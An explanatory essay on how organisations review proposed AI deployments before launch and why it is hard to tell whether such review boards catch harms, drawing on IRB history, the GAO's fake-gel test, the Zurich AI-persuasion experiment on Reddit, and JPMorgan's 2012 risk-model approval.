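# Intake Review Boards for AI Deployments and Whether They Catch Harms

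## How AI use cases are reviewed, and how to tell whether review works

In an intake review, an organisation examines a proposed use of an AI system before that use begins. The person who wants the system submits a proposal. Reviewers classify it by risk and examine it, and then someone with the power to stop the project approves, changes or refuses it. A gate is a point that a project may not pass without this decision being recorded. Reviewers judge each use separately, so one piece of software may need several reviews. For example, a language model that drafts a hospital's newsletter can embarrass the hospital, but using the same model to screen job applicants can keep people from getting work.

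Organizations used advance review in other fields before they applied it to AI. Institutional review boards (IRBs) approve research on human subjects before it begins, model risk committees approve the models that banks rely on before they are used, and privacy reviewers at technology companies check new products before launch. Similar reviews for AI have spread quickly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build or manage AI in companies. Studies from before 2023 mostly found individual advocates improvising. Later studies more often describe compulsory checklists, internal audits, oversight boards drawn from several departments, and risk thresholds that a tool must meet before deployment.

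It is much less clear how often such boards catch harms. Reviewers catch a harm when they stop a harmful proposal or make it safe, and miss one when they let the harmful proposal through. Both outcomes depend on how a proposal moves through review.

### One hiring tool, five steps

Suppose a recruiting manager at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, wants software that ranks job applicants so recruiters read the most promising applications first. The proposal would go through five steps: a decision on whether it is in scope, a description on a form, triage and examination, a decision with conditions, and re-review after changes.

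Mount Sinai's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) defines an "AI Tool" as software for job-related tasks that uses machine learning or other advanced algorithms and "can independently change its own analytical methods". Read literally, this definition excludes a ranking model that a vendor trained once and then froze, although a frozen model can treat applicants as unfairly as one that keeps learning. The policy was evidently meant to cover hiring software, because a separate rule forbids staff to use an AI Tool for screening, recruiting or hiring without written consent from the health system's AI Executive Committee. Still, a manager who wanted to skip review could argue that a frozen model is not an AI Tool.

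The manager might also not realise that there is anything to submit. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), DHInsights' account of a July 2026 meeting of about 50 hospital executives, faculty and sponsors, describes intake committees that see new clinical tools but not the AI features that vendors switch on in products already under contract, such as human-resources systems. Applicant ranking could easily arrive that way. Few hospitals have an automatic way to notice. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee and 10% kept an automated inventory of the AI tools running in their clinical environments.

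If the manager does submit the tool, the next step is to describe it. Mount Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence* page directs staff with an idea for an AI product to an online intake form, and under the policy a tool's sponsor should be able to explain in writing, in simple terms, how the model works and what benefits to expect. For a ranking tool, the useful details would include the data behind the model and what happens to applicants near the bottom of the list. Much of what reviewers learn therefore comes from someone who wants the tool approved. Form designers also have to limit the form's length. *What is the "Perfect" AI Use Case Intake Process?* (2025), an IAPP conference session, warned against asking business owners for too much upfront.

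*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025; RAI stands for responsible AI) provides some direct evidence of what people do with such forms. The researchers spent roughly 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation in 2023. One data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and completed only the part that helped with her immediate task. One team filled in its assessment templates after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied. A data scientist whom the researchers asked about possible concerns immediately said the project had none. The study covered only this organisation, and the researchers worked from notes because they could not record.

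The same researchers then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. Participants assessed possible harms with the help of short fictional stories about their own product going wrong. Those who read surprising, severe and concrete stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and added five times as many new categories of harm. The harms that submitters report to reviewers evidently depend a good deal on how hard the submitters think, even when the form stays the same.

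Triage, the first sorting of submissions, determines how much scrutiny each one receives. Mount Sinai sorts by purpose. Tools for patient care or billing go to its AI Review Board, research tools go to the office that protects human research subjects, and employment tools go to the AI Executive Committee, which must consult the hospital's lawyers. The leader of the relevant department can approve tools for any other use. The ranking tool is an employment tool, so it should go to the Executive Committee, but it might go to a department leader instead if the manager called it "a scheduling aid for recruiters".

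Scope gaming means describing or dividing a project so that it avoids review or receives a lighter one. It occurs at the scope decision or on the intake form, and the project benefits at triage. For example, a manager could divide a project by submitting a program that extracts skills from CVs, getting it approved as clerical help, and later adding a spreadsheet that sorts people by the result. An honest misunderstanding can also lead to a lighter review, and reviewers may be unable to tell the two apart.

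The reviewer of the ranking tool at Mount Sinai must then consider how it limits bias and how the hospital will mitigate what remains, but the policy sets no numerical standard for either. A thorough reviewer might run the tool on past applications, compare how often men and women reach the shortlist, and check whether the people it ranked highly did well in the job, while a less thorough one might just read the vendor's brochure. Practice elsewhere varies about as much. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, a news article on a 2026 poll of 25 health-system executives, reports that 92% of their organisations evaluate outside AI tools before deployment, using methods that range from formal test cases with the vendor to limited pilots.

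At the fourth step, the committee decides whether to approve the ranking tool. If it does, it must work with human-resources or labour-relations staff to make sure the tool complies with the law. Users must be able to override any approved tool, the compliance department adds the tool to its risk assessment, and the technology department records the tool's approved scope of use on a central list.

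Rubber-stamping occurs at this step. A project is rubber-stamped when it is approved without an examination that could have changed the decision, even if there was a long form, a full committee and a signature. The Alan Turing Institute's *Internal Review Boards* lists conditions that encourage this, including pressure to approve projects that bring in revenue and boards whose recommendations managers can ignore. Workload probably encourages it too, because a committee can clear a growing queue fastest by approving what is in it. According to Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* (2025), hospitals' AI committees receive nearly three submissions for every two decisions they make, and more than three quarters of the health systems rely on two or fewer dedicated staff. Elion sells help with vetting technology, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a shortage.

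Some committees do reject proposed uses. *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), a report on an American Hospital Association meeting published by the AHA, describes a 25-member committee at CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, that has rejected 17. During one contract renegotiation, CommonSpirit dropped the vendor of a tool that writes clinical notes because the vendor could not meet its requirements on patient data.

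The last step has no fixed end. Mount Sinai approves each intended use separately, and the sponsor and department leader must review an employment tool at least quarterly for its first 24 months, then at least once a year. The tool should also be evaluated again if it or its use "materially changes". This is a re-review trigger, a change or event defined in advance that sends an approved use back to the reviewers. The trigger is loose because the policy does not define "materially", and because the sponsor and department leader, who are best placed to notice a change, may both prefer to keep the tool running.

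Use-case drift occurs after approval, when a system takes on a new task, serves different people or runs on different data without a new review. The recruiting manager's tool might start with applicants for clerical posts, move on to nurses, and end up ranking current employees for promotion, though each change may look small. Vendors can also cause drift, because many update their models on their own schedule. Executives at the meeting that DHInsights covered offered little detail on who checks a tool eighteen months after launch.

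### What interviews and surveys have found

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) is the closest look at boards of this kind. The researchers interviewed 17 people who build, use or evaluate AI in companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. Eight reported a board that reviews algorithms, and these boards had little in common.

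| Sector | Members | What the board reviews | Power to decide | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and nonprofit representatives | Depends on risk | None | Not specified |
| Technology | At least one technical and one sociotechnical member | Documentation | None | Undecided |
| Health | One third from leadership | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals; issues caught before deployment |
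| Health | Ethics, privacy, security, legal, operational and clinical experts | Documentation | Unanimous vote | Undecided |
| Health | At least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader | Everything | Co-chairs decide | Tools registered; reviews and their outcomes |
| Health | Clinicians | Whatever developers bring to it | None | Not specified |
| Finance | Model risk officers | Everything, in proportion to risk | Consensus | Overdue findings |
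| Finance | Model risk officers | Everything, in proportion to risk | Consensus | Lack of public failures |

Three of the eight boards could not stop anything, so they were advisers rather than gates by the definition above. Five relied on volunteers, and one interviewee found it hard to get timely work from people whose main job was something else. Review times also varied. A bank employee described near-instant approval for low-risk models and two weeks to a month for complex ones, while a health employee described a process of more than a year for tools that touch electronic health records.

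As the column on success shows, only one board counted issues it had caught before deployment. Others tracked registrations, reviews or overdue paperwork, and no interviewee could name a threshold for success on these measures. Hadley and colleagues nevertheless conclude that review boards are among the more impactful forms of internal governance. This judgement rests on how boards seemed to interviewees close to them, and the study did not measure harms.

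The study cannot show how common review boards are, because the researchers deliberately chose people likely to take part in responsible AI work. They approached 35 people, partly at two professional conferences and through social media. The 17 interviewees described eight boards. One person described each board, usually someone in a technical job who saw only part of the organisation. The interviews took place between July and September 2023, before the US executive order on AI that October and before the European Union agreed its AI Act.

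Newer surveys, some of them larger, concentrate on hospitals and mostly measure whether governance exists. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems* reports a 2025 survey by an association of hospital finance managers in which 18% of health systems had mature AI programmes. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), which announced the executive poll that found 92% evaluating outside tools, acknowledges significant gaps in how hospitals validate tools and measure success.

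The wider research literature has a similar weakness, because it relies overwhelmingly on what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, three observed practitioners at work, and two were controlled experiments. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This is a reason to expect weak review, but it too rests mainly on practitioners' accounts.

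Individual institutions sometimes publish counts. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, registered, evaluated and monitored 26 AI models in its committee's first year and reviewed 33 nomograms (charts or calculators that estimate a patient's risk), according to Scottsdale Institute's *Responsible AI Governance in Oncology at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center* (2025). AHA reports 17 refusals and 260 active tools at CommonSpirit. A refusal rate of about 6% calculated from those two numbers would be unreliable, because some of the 260 may predate the committee and one tool may have several uses. Neither institution's counts show how many harmful proposals the reviewers stopped.

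### Why success is hard to measure

When a board refuses a project, nobody sees what the project would have done. If Mount Sinai's committee turned down the ranking tool, nobody would learn whether the tool would have discriminated against anyone, and the manager could still believe that the committee had blocked a good product. Some of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed worried about this because employers cannot see the failures that responsible AI staff prevent, so those staff are often among the first to lose their jobs.

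Other projects never reach the reviewers, because the prospect of review changes what people propose. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study based on interviews with AI ethics professionals, found that some product teams had to think about potential harms in advance because they expected a review. In *How Data and Privacy Compliance Leaders Can Work Together*, John Tucker of McDonald's said that when you fill in a company survey on uses of generative AI, you will "start to second guess yourself". This effect may be one of the larger benefits of review, but counts of refused projects don't include it. It may equally be a drawback, since a tedious form can deter the sponsor of a harmless project as easily as the sponsor of a dangerous one. The testimony also comes largely from people who work in ethics or compliance.

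Harms that a board misses surface late. An applicant whom the tool ranks last will probably receive an ordinary rejection and may not know that software was involved. Even an applicant who suspects it sees only one result, and discrimination shows up as a pattern across hundreds. Until someone compares those results, the approval looks sound, and a board that judges itself by the absence of public failures will count it as a success.

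A board's refusal rate is a poor measure of how many harmful proposals it catches. Suppose two boards each receive the same 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are harmful, and each refuses 20. The first board refuses exactly the harmful ones. The second picks its refusals at random, so each harmful proposal has a 20 in 1,000 chance of being refused. On average, the second board catches 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 harmful proposals, and about two times in three it catches none.

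| | Refusal rate | Harmful proposals refused | Harmless proposals refused | Harmful proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate board | 2% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Random board (average) | 2% | 0.4 | 19.6 | 19.6 |

The two boards' annual reports could be identical. Of the random board's 980 approvals, 2% are harmful, the same share as among the original submissions, so its review has made the approved projects no safer. Tracking the approved projects would eventually distinguish the boards, but slowly. If one harm in ten comes to light within a year, the random board should expect about two known incidents, with roughly a one in eight chance of none.

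Refusal rates can fall as protection improves. Suppose the sponsors of 15 harmful projects drop them before submission because of the accurate board's reputation. The board then sees 985 proposals and refuses five, a rate of 0.5%, and still nothing harmful goes live. A board could also approve all 1,000 proposals but attach conditions that made the 20 harmful ones safe. It would have caught all 20 with a refusal rate of zero.

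To tell good boards from bad ones, we need to know which proposals were harmful, independently of what the board decided. An investigator can test a board by submitting a deliberately flawed proposal, but more often the evidence comes from a project that went ahead and whose consequences later became public. These public cases can't show what proportion of harms review stops, because a scandal is more likely to leave documents than a harm the board prevented. They can show where in the process a particular harm got through, if the evidence is good enough to answer four questions.

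1. What did the reviewers see? They may have had the system itself, test results, or only the sponsor's description, and they may have seen nothing because nobody submitted the project.
2. What did they decide? A refusal, an approval with conditions and advice that managers were free to ignore are different decisions, even if the project went ahead after all three.
3. What happened afterwards? This includes who came to harm, and whether the use that harmed them was the one that the reviewers had approved.
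4. What exposed the problem? It might have been the organisation's own monitoring, or it might have been an employee, a journalist, a court or one of the people harmed.

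## Institutional review boards: an undercover test and a study that changed after approval

IRBs have reviewed research on human subjects for half a century, far longer than committees have reviewed AI. Investigators have also tested IRBs directly by writing a deliberately dangerous proposal, sending it to three boards and comparing the results.

US law has required the boards since 1974. In 1972, the Associated Press reported on a Public Health Service study in Tuskegee that had followed hundreds of Black men since 1932 to record the natural course of syphilis. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men who had the disease until the story came out. Congress responded with the National Research Act, as *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), recounts. The Act required institutions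 that applied for federal health grants to set up a board if their research involved people.

A board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and the research cannot begin without its approval. Before approving a study, members must find that the researchers have minimized risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, that participants will give informed consent, and that the study protects their privacy. A board needs at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist. It must review riskier studies again at least once a year, and researchers need its agreement before they change an approved study. These rules apply to research that federal agencies support and to tests of products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, so they don't cover some privately funded research.

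### The gel that did not exist

In 2008 GAO investigators invented a medical device called Adhesiabloc, a gel for use inside women's bodies after surgery. The company behind it consisted of a website and a mailbox. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, described the operation to a House subcommittee. The investigators had no expertise in the subject. They took the gel's specifications from the internet, left parts of the study plan vague, and forged a CV and a medical licence for the researcher who would run the study.

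Adhesiabloc matched several of FDA's examples of a "significant risk" device. A company normally needs permission from both FDA and a review board to test such a device on people. The investigators got around the FDA requirement by falsely claiming that the agency had already cleared the gel for sale as substantially equivalent to a product on the market. Anyone could have checked this in FDA's online database, which had no record of the gel.

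The investigators sent the plan to three independent boards, meaning private boards outside the organisation doing the research. Coast IRB approved it 7–0, after discussing the gel at a full meeting and sending the paperwork back once to ask for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. The investigators rewrote the form using medical information from the internet. According to the minutes, the gel was "probably very safe" and needed no risk assessment, because the members took the supposed FDA clearance as sufficient evidence. They never asked to see the animal studies that the plan mentioned, which did not exist.

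The other two boards received the same plan. One asked for the results of the animal studies. The other asked for a diagram of the surgeon's incisions and wanted to know when and where the tests would happen. The investigators could not answer, so they withdrew both applications. In later telephone calls, an employee of one board called the plan "junk". A member of the other said that his board had voted unanimously to reject it and that it was the riskiest thing he had seen there. People may exaggerate their alarm once they know a proposal was a trap, but the boards had sent their written questions while they still believed the gel was real.

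Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told the subcommittee that his company was the victim of a fraud. This defence is partly fair, since none of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence, and a board that treated every applicant as a liar would get through very little work. But the other two boards stopped the gel without detecting the fraud, by asking for evidence of safety that an honest applicant would have had to hand. Coast approved the plan without that evidence. The false claim about clearance was a form of scope gaming. Once Coast's members believed it, the gel no longer needed a risk assessment, and they asked only for minor changes to the paperwork.

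FDA sent Coast a warning letter in April 2009. Coast agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or allow new participants into existing ones, and it later closed, according to GAO. More than 70 agreements between researchers and the federal government had listed Coast as a reviewing board, and it had approved trials of drugs from major pharmaceutical companies.

One approval out of three is weak evidence about boards in general. Even if GAO had picked the boards at random, the 95% confidence interval for the approval rate of a plan this bad would run from about 1% to 91%. But GAO chose boards whose initial paperwork looked less burdensome than others', which may have biased the sample towards lax ones. All three were independent boards, so the result may not apply to university boards.

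A dishonest sponsor, however, needs only one approval, so the average board hardly matters. If one board in ten would pass a bad plan, a sponsor who tried five boards at random would have a 41% chance of getting it approved (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Some sponsors seem to have looked for easier boards. GAO's *Scientific Research* (1996) mentions several cases in which companies moved projects away from institutions where reviewers had raised concerns.

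GAO also set up a fake board, which advertised "Fast Approval!" online and in newspapers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) registered it through an online form and listed it in a public directory. A real company then asked the fake board to approve a new clinic for trials that involved invasive surgery, and five other companies enquired about the board's services. Because the trials were privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have let them start at the clinic without registering with any federal agency. GAO turned the company away and destroyed its documents.

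Researchers who want federal money must first file an assurance, a promise to follow the ethical rules that also names the board they will use. The investigators had their fake gel company file one naming their fake board. HHS approved it, although the law required the department to consider whether the board was adequate. Three employees were handling about 300 board registrations and 300 assurances a month, and officials told Kutz that they did not check whether the information was true. They said more checking would not be worthwhile even with more resources, since a later application for funding would probably expose a liar. But a fraudster could benefit from an assurance without applying for funding. Staff at one of the boards that objected to the gel said the company's federal assurance number had made it look credible. HHS has since added warnings to its website that registration does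 not mean anyone has evaluated a board's competence.

### Do the boards protect people?

In the mid-1990s GAO interviewed officials, researchers, ethicists and drug industry representatives about whether federal oversight worked. It concluded in 1996 that oversight appeared to have reduced the likelihood of serious abuses comparable to Tuskegee. The boards had made researchers more aware of ethical standards, and their presence deterred violations. GAO acknowledged that little data directly measured these effects.

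The conclusion is plausible but hard to test, since refusal rates do not measure deterrence. The absence of another Tuskegee was also weaker evidence than it seems, because that study ran for 40 years before the press exposed it, and by 1996 the law had required boards for only 22 years. GAO even took the detection of abuses as a sign that oversight was working, so it is difficult to say what evidence would have counted against the boards.

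The same investigation found that some boards reviewed studies too quickly to examine much. FDA had found one that reviewed as many as 200 proposals and ongoing studies in a single meeting, and some boards spent only a minute or two on each study. Members said they spent much of their meetings on consent forms, at the expense of the research design. Boards often reviewed ongoing studies superficially or not at all, and they relied on researchers' own reports. One board had approved an experimental device for 75 people. A surgeon told the board he had implanted it in 37, but federal investigators, not the board, discovered that he and his colleagues had implanted it in 258.

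Boards also disagree about the same study, both in extreme cases like Adhesiabloc and when the proposal is honest. In a trial of whether the drug tamoxifen could prevent breast cancer, the consent documents at some sites left out potentially fatal risks, including uterine cancer and embolism. Laura Stark of Vanderbilt University, who interviewed members of three boards and a sample of board chairs for a 2012 book, has described different boards reaching different decisions on one protocol. In *OHRP and FDA Webinar Summary and Resources*, Salim (2025) reports her explanation that each board builds up local precedents and is often fair by its own standards. This consistency helps researchers learn what their board expects, but participants' protection still depends partly on which board happened to review the study.

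Even regulators can struggle to judge whether a board made the right decision. A trial at 22 US sites between 2004 and 2009 compared higher and lower oxygen levels for premature babies, both within accepted medical guidelines. More babies died in the lower-oxygen group, while more in the higher-oxygen group developed an eye disorder that can cause blindness. In 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees boards, found that the lead university's board had approved consent documents that failed to describe these risks. OHRP then put its enforcement on hold while it developed guidance on what counts as a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, and it was still finalising that guidance ten years later.

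Until recently, each site in a large study might use its own board. This was slow, and experts told GAO in 1996 that boards could feel pressure to hold back their concerns once most of the others had approved. Since 2020, HHS-supported research at more than one institution has generally had to use a single board. This prevents contradictory rulings, but one board's mistake can now affect participants at every site.

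By 2023 about 1,800 organisations were running some 2,300 US boards, and the government knew little about how well they worked. Between 2010 and 2021 FDA inspected an average of 133 boards a year. OHRP did about seven inspections a year, covering less than 1% of the boards it oversees. Inspectors mainly checked whether boards followed the regulations, and the faults that most often led to an FDA warning or restriction were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. But a board can keep excellent minutes and still make a terrible decision. Coast kept minutes, and GAO learned from them what its members thought of Adhesiabloc.

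The results also varied by inspecting agency. FDA put 4% of its inspections in the most serious category. OHRP, whose teams read more files and sit in on meetings, found that boards had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections. The two figures use different thresholds, and OHRP completed only 29 routine inspections in twelve years. Still, a clean FDA inspection may reflect how brief the inspection was more than how well the board works.

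Independent boards like Coast made up 2% of US boards in 2021 but reviewed 48% of the research on investigational drugs in FDA's data, up from 25% in 2012. Pandemic restrictions at universities and hospitals may have inflated the 48% figure. Speed is part of these boards' appeal. In a small sample, two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks to give final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. Some policymakers worry that boards which earn more by reviewing more studies will be less careful. FDA's inspection data slightly support this concern, since 7% of inspections of independent boards ended in the most serious category, but few inspections involved such boards. FDA later calculated that independent boards accounted for less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection in 2023 and 2024, and it now plans to visit each one at least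 every five years.

GAO's main finding in 2023 was that neither agency had assessed how well boards protect people, although the department's own inspector general had recommended work on performance measures in 1998 and a presidential commission had asked for something similar in 2011. GAO cited four reviews, including a 2011 systematic review of empirical studies by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady, as evidence that no validated measure of protection existed. Measurement is difficult partly because sponsors, researchers and hospitals also protect participants, which makes it hard to isolate what a board adds. Nine of the 11 boards that GAO interviewed collected performance data, but mostly on volume, turnaround times, customer satisfaction and compliance. One surveyed research participants about their experience.

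GAO recommended that the agencies gather experts to find better measures, and suggested several, including sending boards mock protocols to see whether they noticed the ethical problems. The Adhesiabloc test did this with one protocol and three boards. A larger test, with many boards and protocols of known quality, would give the first real estimate of how often boards miss a serious flaw and how often they obstruct a sound study.

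No such estimate has appeared, although the agencies did consult. SACHRP (2023), the federal advisory committee on human research protections, recommended more inspections, accreditation and training, but conceded that these are only proxies for effectiveness. It also asked for grants to study how to measure effectiveness itself. In October 2024 OHRP and FDA held a two-hour public webinar on four possible approaches: checking studies after approval, accreditation and peer review, participants' experiences, and the quality of boards' deliberations. Each has problems. For example, Luke Gelinas, who chairs a board at the independent review company Advarra, warned that participants may have a bad experience for reasons unrelated to the board. The speakers concluded that the field still needed to agree on what "effectiveness" means.

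OHRP's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024) calls this webinar the "culmination" of the effort to convene interested parties. The institutions behind that effort then shrank. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reported that SACHRP's March 2025 meeting did not take place and that its website listed no others. Defino's *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (2025) reports that OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost her job in July 2025 after six months. In May 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation on effectiveness as partly addressed, with no progress recorded after June 2024. Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy, asks Congress to make HHS develop the missing measures in its policy brief *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*.

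### AI-written arguments on Reddit

Coast's members missed what was wrong with a proposal, whereas reviewers at the University of Zurich saw the main problems with a study that went ahead anyway.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers there used AI-powered accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit with nearly four million members. People post an opinion on the forum and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive language models are in ordinary life, since participants in laboratory studies know that someone is watching them. *Can AI Change Your View?*, their preliminary write-up, explains the method. Software selected suitable posts and assigned each at random to one of three treatments. Language models drafted 16 replies, another model chose the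 best, and an account posted it after a delay that made it look natural. The researchers reported these results:

| Treatment | What the model worked from | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and the poster's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, after training on earlier replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
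| Human comparison | Ordinary users' replies | 3% | 2–3% |

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded more than half because the posts later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478. The human replies were also not randomly assigned. Both points are reasons for caution about the headline finding that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The comparison between the AI treatments is more informative for an ethics reviewer. To personalise a reply, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed who they were. This was the most intrusive treatment, and the study detected no advantage over the generic one.

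The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had considered the project in April 2024. According to the university's account in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the submission covered four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse". One would put AI agents into online forums, and Swissinfo reports that it was the only one to use bots. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

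The experiment plainly did not follow the last two recommendations. The researchers did not tell any of the people they were trying to persuade about the experiment, and the forum prohibited AI-written comments. The university explained that the committee's recommendations are not legally binding. The committee could therefore advise the researchers but not stop them, like three of the eight AI boards that Hadley and colleagues described. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved the study, without mentioning that it had also advised against the concealment and rule-breaking on which the whole design depended.

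The forum's moderators said that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers later switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. The university's statement is consistent with this sequence. It describes a project about values, submitted in April 2024, seven months before the first comments appeared, but does not establish exactly when the plan changed. If the moderators are right, this was use-case drift, which also occurs when customers find new uses for a commercial service. The change mattered because profiling strangers from their posting history raises privacy questions that replying to a single post does not. A second review might have raised those questions, but the committee had no power to stop either version of the study.

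The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it, as they had always planned to do afterwards. By their account, no user had raised a suspicion that AI had written the comments. Ho (2025), in the *Washington Post*, reports that they informed the moderators as "part of a disclosure step". The moderators complained to the university and, in late April 2025, told the forum's users. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* lists some of the identities the accounts assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A researcher had checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted, but the team evidently did not count a false claim to have survived rape as harmful.

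The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. That is a real alternative, though it could not have shown how posters would respond to AI replies in a live argument. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist who sits on Switzerland's national advisory commission, took a stricter view of consent in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), saying that participants must know about a study's possible risks even when those risks are low.

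The university at first largely defended the project. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Neither side had measured the effect on users, and the dispute was largely about whether such deception is itself a harm. Reddit's chief lawyer then said the company was considering legal action, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

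The ethics committee also announced that it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. This would let people like the forum's moderators see future plans in advance. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first but will not accept the manipulation of their users. Unless the committee's advice becomes binding, however, researchers could still go ahead without involving moderators.

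## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model and the bank committees that approve models

The Zurich ethics committee could only advise the researchers who came to it, but at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, staff who wanted to change how they measured trading risk needed approval from a Model Review Group in the bank's risk division. In January 2012 the group approved a model that halved the measured risk of the office that ran a large London portfolio. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

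*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a bipartisan staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the fullest account of the approval. Investigators collected nearly 90,000 documents, including emails in which the reviewers listed the model's faults. Several former London employees declined interviews, so the evidence about their motives comes largely from emails and recorded calls.

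### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a set share of days. One way to calculate it is to work out what today's holdings would have gained or lost on each of the last 100 trading days. Suppose the six largest losses are $30 million, $22 million, $17 million, $14 million, $11 million and $10 million. Losses exceeded $10 million on five days in 100, so the portfolio's one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $10 million. Losses can be much larger than the VaR. If the worst day had cost $300 million instead of $30 million, the VaR would still be $10 million.

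JPMorgan used a variant that depends on the size of the worst losses. It averaged the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days, according to the bank's lead examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. If daily results follow a bell curve, the average of the worst eighth of days is almost exactly the 95% threshold, about 1.65 standard deviations below the mean. Both methods assume that tomorrow will resemble the recent past.

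Banks use VaR to limit the risk traders can take. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion of excess deposits, had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million. When a unit exceeds its limit, managers can make it sell some holdings, raise the limit, or change the model, which may lower the unit's VaR without changing its portfolio.

### What regulators asked of model reviewers

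In April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan approved the new model, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They advised banks to keep an inventory of their models so that managers knew which ones they relied on and for what. They also advised that people independent of a model's developers and users validate it by examining its theory and data, testing it, and comparing its results with what later happened. These reviewers were to keep monitoring the model after approval because markets and uses change.

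Back-testing a VaR model means comparing its estimates with later results. Over 100 days, losses should exceed a 95% VaR about five times. If they exceed it 15 times, the model is probably understating risk, and if they never exceed it, the model may be overstating risk.

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was effective challenge, meaning critical examination by people who can identify a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. The regulators thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the trading desk has little incentive to object. One who can't follow the mathematics will miss errors, and one whom managers routinely overrule may not get errors fixed even after finding them all. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to bar or tightly restrict the model's use until it had fixed them.

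SR 11-7 was guidance, but a binding regulation required banks to get the OCC's approval for models that determined how much capital they had to hold. A VaR model for internal limits didn't need that approval, so the bank could approve it itself.

### Who wanted the new model

The London portfolio consisted of credit derivatives, contracts that work somewhat like insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. One side pays regular premiums, and the other pays out if a company defaults. The traders held large positions on both sides.

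In 2011 the bank told the Chief Investment Office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which help determine how much capital a bank must hold. On 22 December Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, sent the head of the office, Ina Drew, a plan to cut the figure by $13 billion. More than half of the cut, $7 billion, would come from changing models rather than holding fewer risky assets. He expected only $0.5 billion from the VaR model, but a lower VaR would also give the traders more room under their limits.

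Martin-Artajo had already asked Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders, to design the new model. Hagan had never designed a VaR model. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he built it in about two months, adapting a model he was already working on, and felt "rushed". The bank called it somewhat unusual for an employee to design the risk model for their own business unit, but said this did not break its rules. Any independent scrutiny would therefore have to come from the reviewers.

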